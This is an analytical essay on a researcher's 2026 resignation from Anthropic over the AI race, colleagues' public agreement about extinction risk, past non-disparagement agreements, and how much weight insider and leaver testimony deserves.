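On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher at Anthropic, resigned and explained why in seven posts on X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The software blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views of the first post within five days, about 28 times as many as the best-known earlier resignation from OpenAI received.

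Reports differ on how long he had worked at Anthropic. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) gives three years, but he had written that he spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, as MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months. paddo also gives four months but says he joined in July, which would make it ten weeks at most, and mentions critics who say six.

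Coxon's own figure is probably right. It fits his statement that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, or became his to keep, since employees there must first stay six months. He gave up shares he hadn't yet earned, but that was still a real sacrifice, because two more months at a company about to list would presumably have paid very well. A commentator in Fortune (2026) thought this sacrifice protected him from the charge of self-interest.

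He kept his shares in OpenAI, a competitor that might benefit from damage to Anthropic's reputation. But he accused both companies in the same sentence, and he suggested the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving models, which would probably have lowered the value of his OpenAI shares. Sceptics also noticed that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his thread appeared. The timing shows that he planned the announcement, which is common practice.

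Coxon's most useful evidence concerns what people at the companies believe. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press, but that he hears the same people "express fear privately", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). A leader who invented the danger to sell products or win favourable laws would sound more frightened in public than among colleagues. If Coxon's account is accurate, David Sacks was wrong to accuse Anthropic of fear-mongering. The account does support Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic plays down the danger in its S-1 to seem normal.

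He was milder about the company's conduct than his posts suggest. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would, because people under pressure to race have to "cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing their models. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which made it easier to justify pushing ahead.

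Coxon says he saw no recklessness at Anthropic, but he spent only four months in one department, so his account is weak evidence that the company is careful. Critics still can't cite him as a witness to recklessness, because his complaint that neither company "is acting responsibly" was about the race itself. Stanciuc (2026) makes this distinction in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, writing that Coxon never called the safety work fake, but thought it was too weak for the pressure on it and that private companies shouldn't be making such a decision alone.

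### Colleagues who agreed with him and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he put the probability above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

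The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport found such replies more shocking than the resignation. In another reply, Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team according to Fortune (2026), wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Marks and a colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". One serving safety researcher at the company said that developers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but can't robustly align them. The plan, as far as there is one, is to make each generation good enough at alignment to help align the next. The researcher said they stay in the hope of making extinction less likely, and that many people in the industry desperately want to slow down.

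Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, so it is weak evidence of how dangerous AI is and better evidence about Hubinger himself. He was speaking against his own financial interest, since his employer filed to sell shares seven weeks later and he presumably owns some. Frightening talk may sometimes make a product sound powerful, as cynics say, but it is hard to imagine a bank choosing Claude because the head of alignment science, who is in a good position to know, says the company doesn't know how to control what it plans to build.

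Stanciuc concludes that the exchange revealed a trap rather than hypocrisy, because everyone involved seems to believe in the danger and nobody thinks they can stop alone. That fairly describes how the situation looks from inside, but it leaves out the possibility that the people in the trap helped build it and are still strengthening it.

On 13 September, a day after his first essay on pacing AI development came out, Amodei said on CNN that he and Coxon agreed on far more than they disagreed on. In paddo's comparison, the two men agree on the problem but not the solution. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon also thought nobody should launch the last stage of AI development from "a private company's Slack". According to paddo, Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", and the real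 dispute was over who should be in charge.

That verdict was fair in September but is too harsh now. Anthropic has since reported a six-week delay to training, and Amodei has asked for legal limits on speed, though these are much smaller steps than a ban.

### Departures, arrivals and agreements not to talk

Mrinank Sharma resigned in February, before Coxon, with a letter about the pressure to set aside what matters most. Mills points out that researchers at other companies, particularly Google, have also left over safety, but after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested.

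Jan Leike moved in the other direction. He left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. Someone who has just quit a job over safety is unlikely to join a company he thinks is only pretending to care about it, so his move was good evidence of Anthropic's reputation among specialists at the time.

The motives of recent hires are harder to judge. Haranas (2026), in *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*, lists co-founders of OpenAI and xAI, the president of Microsoft's AI platform and a former head of data centre construction at Meta. They may care about safety, but a company expecting to go public at nearly $1 trillion could attract such people without a safety mission. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a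 movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

For some time, some people who left Anthropic could not speak freely about it. The company had offered severance agreements that forbade departing employees to criticise it or to reveal that they had agreed not to. The handful of public protests from a staff of 5,300 is therefore not reliable evidence that nearly everyone else is satisfied.

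OpenAI backed away from similar agreements after they became public in May 2024. Anthropic addressed its own only that July, after Oliver Habryka of Lightcone said publicly that they existed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company had recognised the practice conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms. He said anyone who had signed was free to say so and to raise safety concerns, and that "we regret that some previous agreements were unclear on this point".

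Habryka called the last remark a "straightforward lie", because the agreements he had seen were perfectly clear about secrecy. Neel Nanda, a former employee, confirmed that his agreement had explicitly barred him from discussing its existence, and said the company had since released him. McCandlish wrote that "some" agreements were unclear, so he may have had others in mind. But his description was misleading about the agreements that mattered most. The company asks outsiders to trust it on safety, yet it had kept some of its best-informed critics quiet until someone exposed the practice. It then dropped the restriction, which makes the silence of later leavers more informative than that of earlier ones.

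According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic's founders also seem to have signed a mutual non-disparagement agreement when they left OpenAI. If so, the people who were there may not have given a fully candid account of the split.

### The break with former allies

For most of its history, Anthropic counted AI safety researchers and policy specialists among its closest allies. By the time it went public, some prominent ones saw it as a threat. "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community," Steven Adler told Nolan. After leaving OpenAI, Adler co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them.

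Adler and the protesters mainly object to what Anthropic is building. A spokesperson replied that the company remains "true to our vision" of AI that puts safety and humans at the centre. The spokesperson was addressing doubts about Anthropic's intentions, so someone could accept the statement completely and still join the protest.

In a long online post in November 2025, the critic who called Jack Clark's remark about New York's RAISE Act a lie attacked the honesty of Anthropic's leaders and argued that the company would remain untrustworthy unless its governance changed. He cited the supposed promise to release only second-best models, the lobbying over SB 1047, the quiet edits to the Responsible Scaling Policy and the secret severance terms. His main argument was that leaders who were simply learning would change their minds in various directions, but Anthropic's changes kept making it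 more like OpenAI. He asked employees to press for stronger governance and to consider no longer working to make models more capable.

The pattern was more convincing when he wrote than it is now. Anthropic has since refused the Pentagon, called for binding regulation and delayed a training run, none of which fits a steady drift towards looser behaviour. But it has also abandoned its commitment to pause and circulated a weak bill in Congress, both of which he could add to his list.

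Many of the author's sources were anonymous, though he said he had reviewed supporting documents in some cases. He withdrew one quotation after a reader pointed out that it was another person's recollection of a private conversation. One commenter, who disclosed that about two-thirds of their wealth was in OpenAI shares, thought "untrustworthy" was too vague to be useful unless the author said whether he was comparing Anthropic with other AI companies, companies in general or some stated standard. The commenter advised readers to use the post as a collection of links and mostly ignore the story connecting them. The author asked for specific errors and complained that he mostly got remarks about tone.

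Another reader thought it was a mistake to speak of trusting a company, since it consists of many people who control different things. The reader agreed that Anthropic's staff believe their leaders too readily, and thought the leaders had been either dishonest or careless in predicting whether they would push the frontier, though pushing it had probably been good for the world. The reader worried most that the leaders are much less afraid of badly misaligned AI than they should be and might keep building when the evidence was ambiguous, a concern that "has nothing to do with whether they're honest".

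That worry matters more than most of the accusations in the post, because an honest chief executive who underestimates the danger could do more harm than an evasive one who judges it correctly.

A member of Anthropic's alignment team answered that he had plenty of private information pointing the other way, and that several of the people cited had lied about the company before. Outsiders can't check his claims or the author's anonymous sources. A more useful reply came from a reader who doubted that the leaders could be conspiring to deceive their staff, since the company is full of people who would quit over that, some of whom had already quit OpenAI. This reader expected more ordinary failings, such as biased beliefs, self-serving accounts that don't feel like lies, and mistakes that nobody in a large organisation catches. The author said this was closer to his own view than a deliberate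 plot was.

Another commenter did think the leaders had sold out. In late 2025 this person put Amodei's fortune at about $3.7 billion, predicted it would pass $10 billion within a couple of years, and argued that almost anybody would betray their principles for that much. The prediction came true within a year. The claim about human nature is doubtful. As someone replied at the time, most people wouldn't knowingly endanger others for profit. Even if the claim were true, Amodei's wealth would be little evidence of whether he ever meant what he said.

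Readers' judgements also depended on how likely they thought catastrophe was. People who think it unlikely see Anthropic as a responsible competitor making the usual compromises, which people who think it likely find unforgivable. Much of the split between Anthropic and its former allies may therefore come from a disagreement about how dangerous AI is, which neither side can settle by examining the company's character.

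### How far to believe insiders

Hubinger can say with authority whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence. METR's review a month later supports him, since it attributed the low risk from current models mainly to their limited abilities. Coxon can report how frightened his colleagues sounded. But working at Anthropic gives them little evidence about whether its strategy makes the world safer, because they can't see its effects on rivals. An employee may also know Amodei well without knowing how his successor would behave.

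Employees who stay have several reasons to think well of the company. Anyone who concluded that it was dangerous would feel some duty to leave, and might lose unvested shares, close colleagues and interesting work. It is much more comfortable to conclude that the company is fairly responsible. Most people who reach that conclusion will have done so honestly, which makes the bias hard for them to notice.

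Leavers have biases too. Someone who has given up a fortune over a principle doesn't want to learn that the principle was mistaken, and a dramatic warning can start a new career. The leavers the public hears from are also unusual. If, hypothetically, a tenth of Anthropic's staff left in a year, that would be 530 people, and perhaps two of them would make headlines. The rest might have left because they were exhausted, wanted to start a company or could now afford to retire.

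Testimony deserves most weight when it goes against the speaker's interest or weakens the speaker's case. Hubinger's admission goes against his interest. Coxon's statement that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety weakens his case, because the opposite would have made a much better story. An OpenAI employee who answered the 2025 post said they were glad Anthropic existed and praised its safety research, which is more persuasive than the same praise from Anthropic's staff.

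The post suggested that employees write down in advance what evidence would make them leave. The member of the alignment team said he already had such a list, but he hasn't published it. If he and others gave dated copies to someone outside the company, the fact that they stayed would be much better evidence. Without those copies, outsiders can't tell whether an employee who stays has seen nothing alarming or has quietly revised the list.
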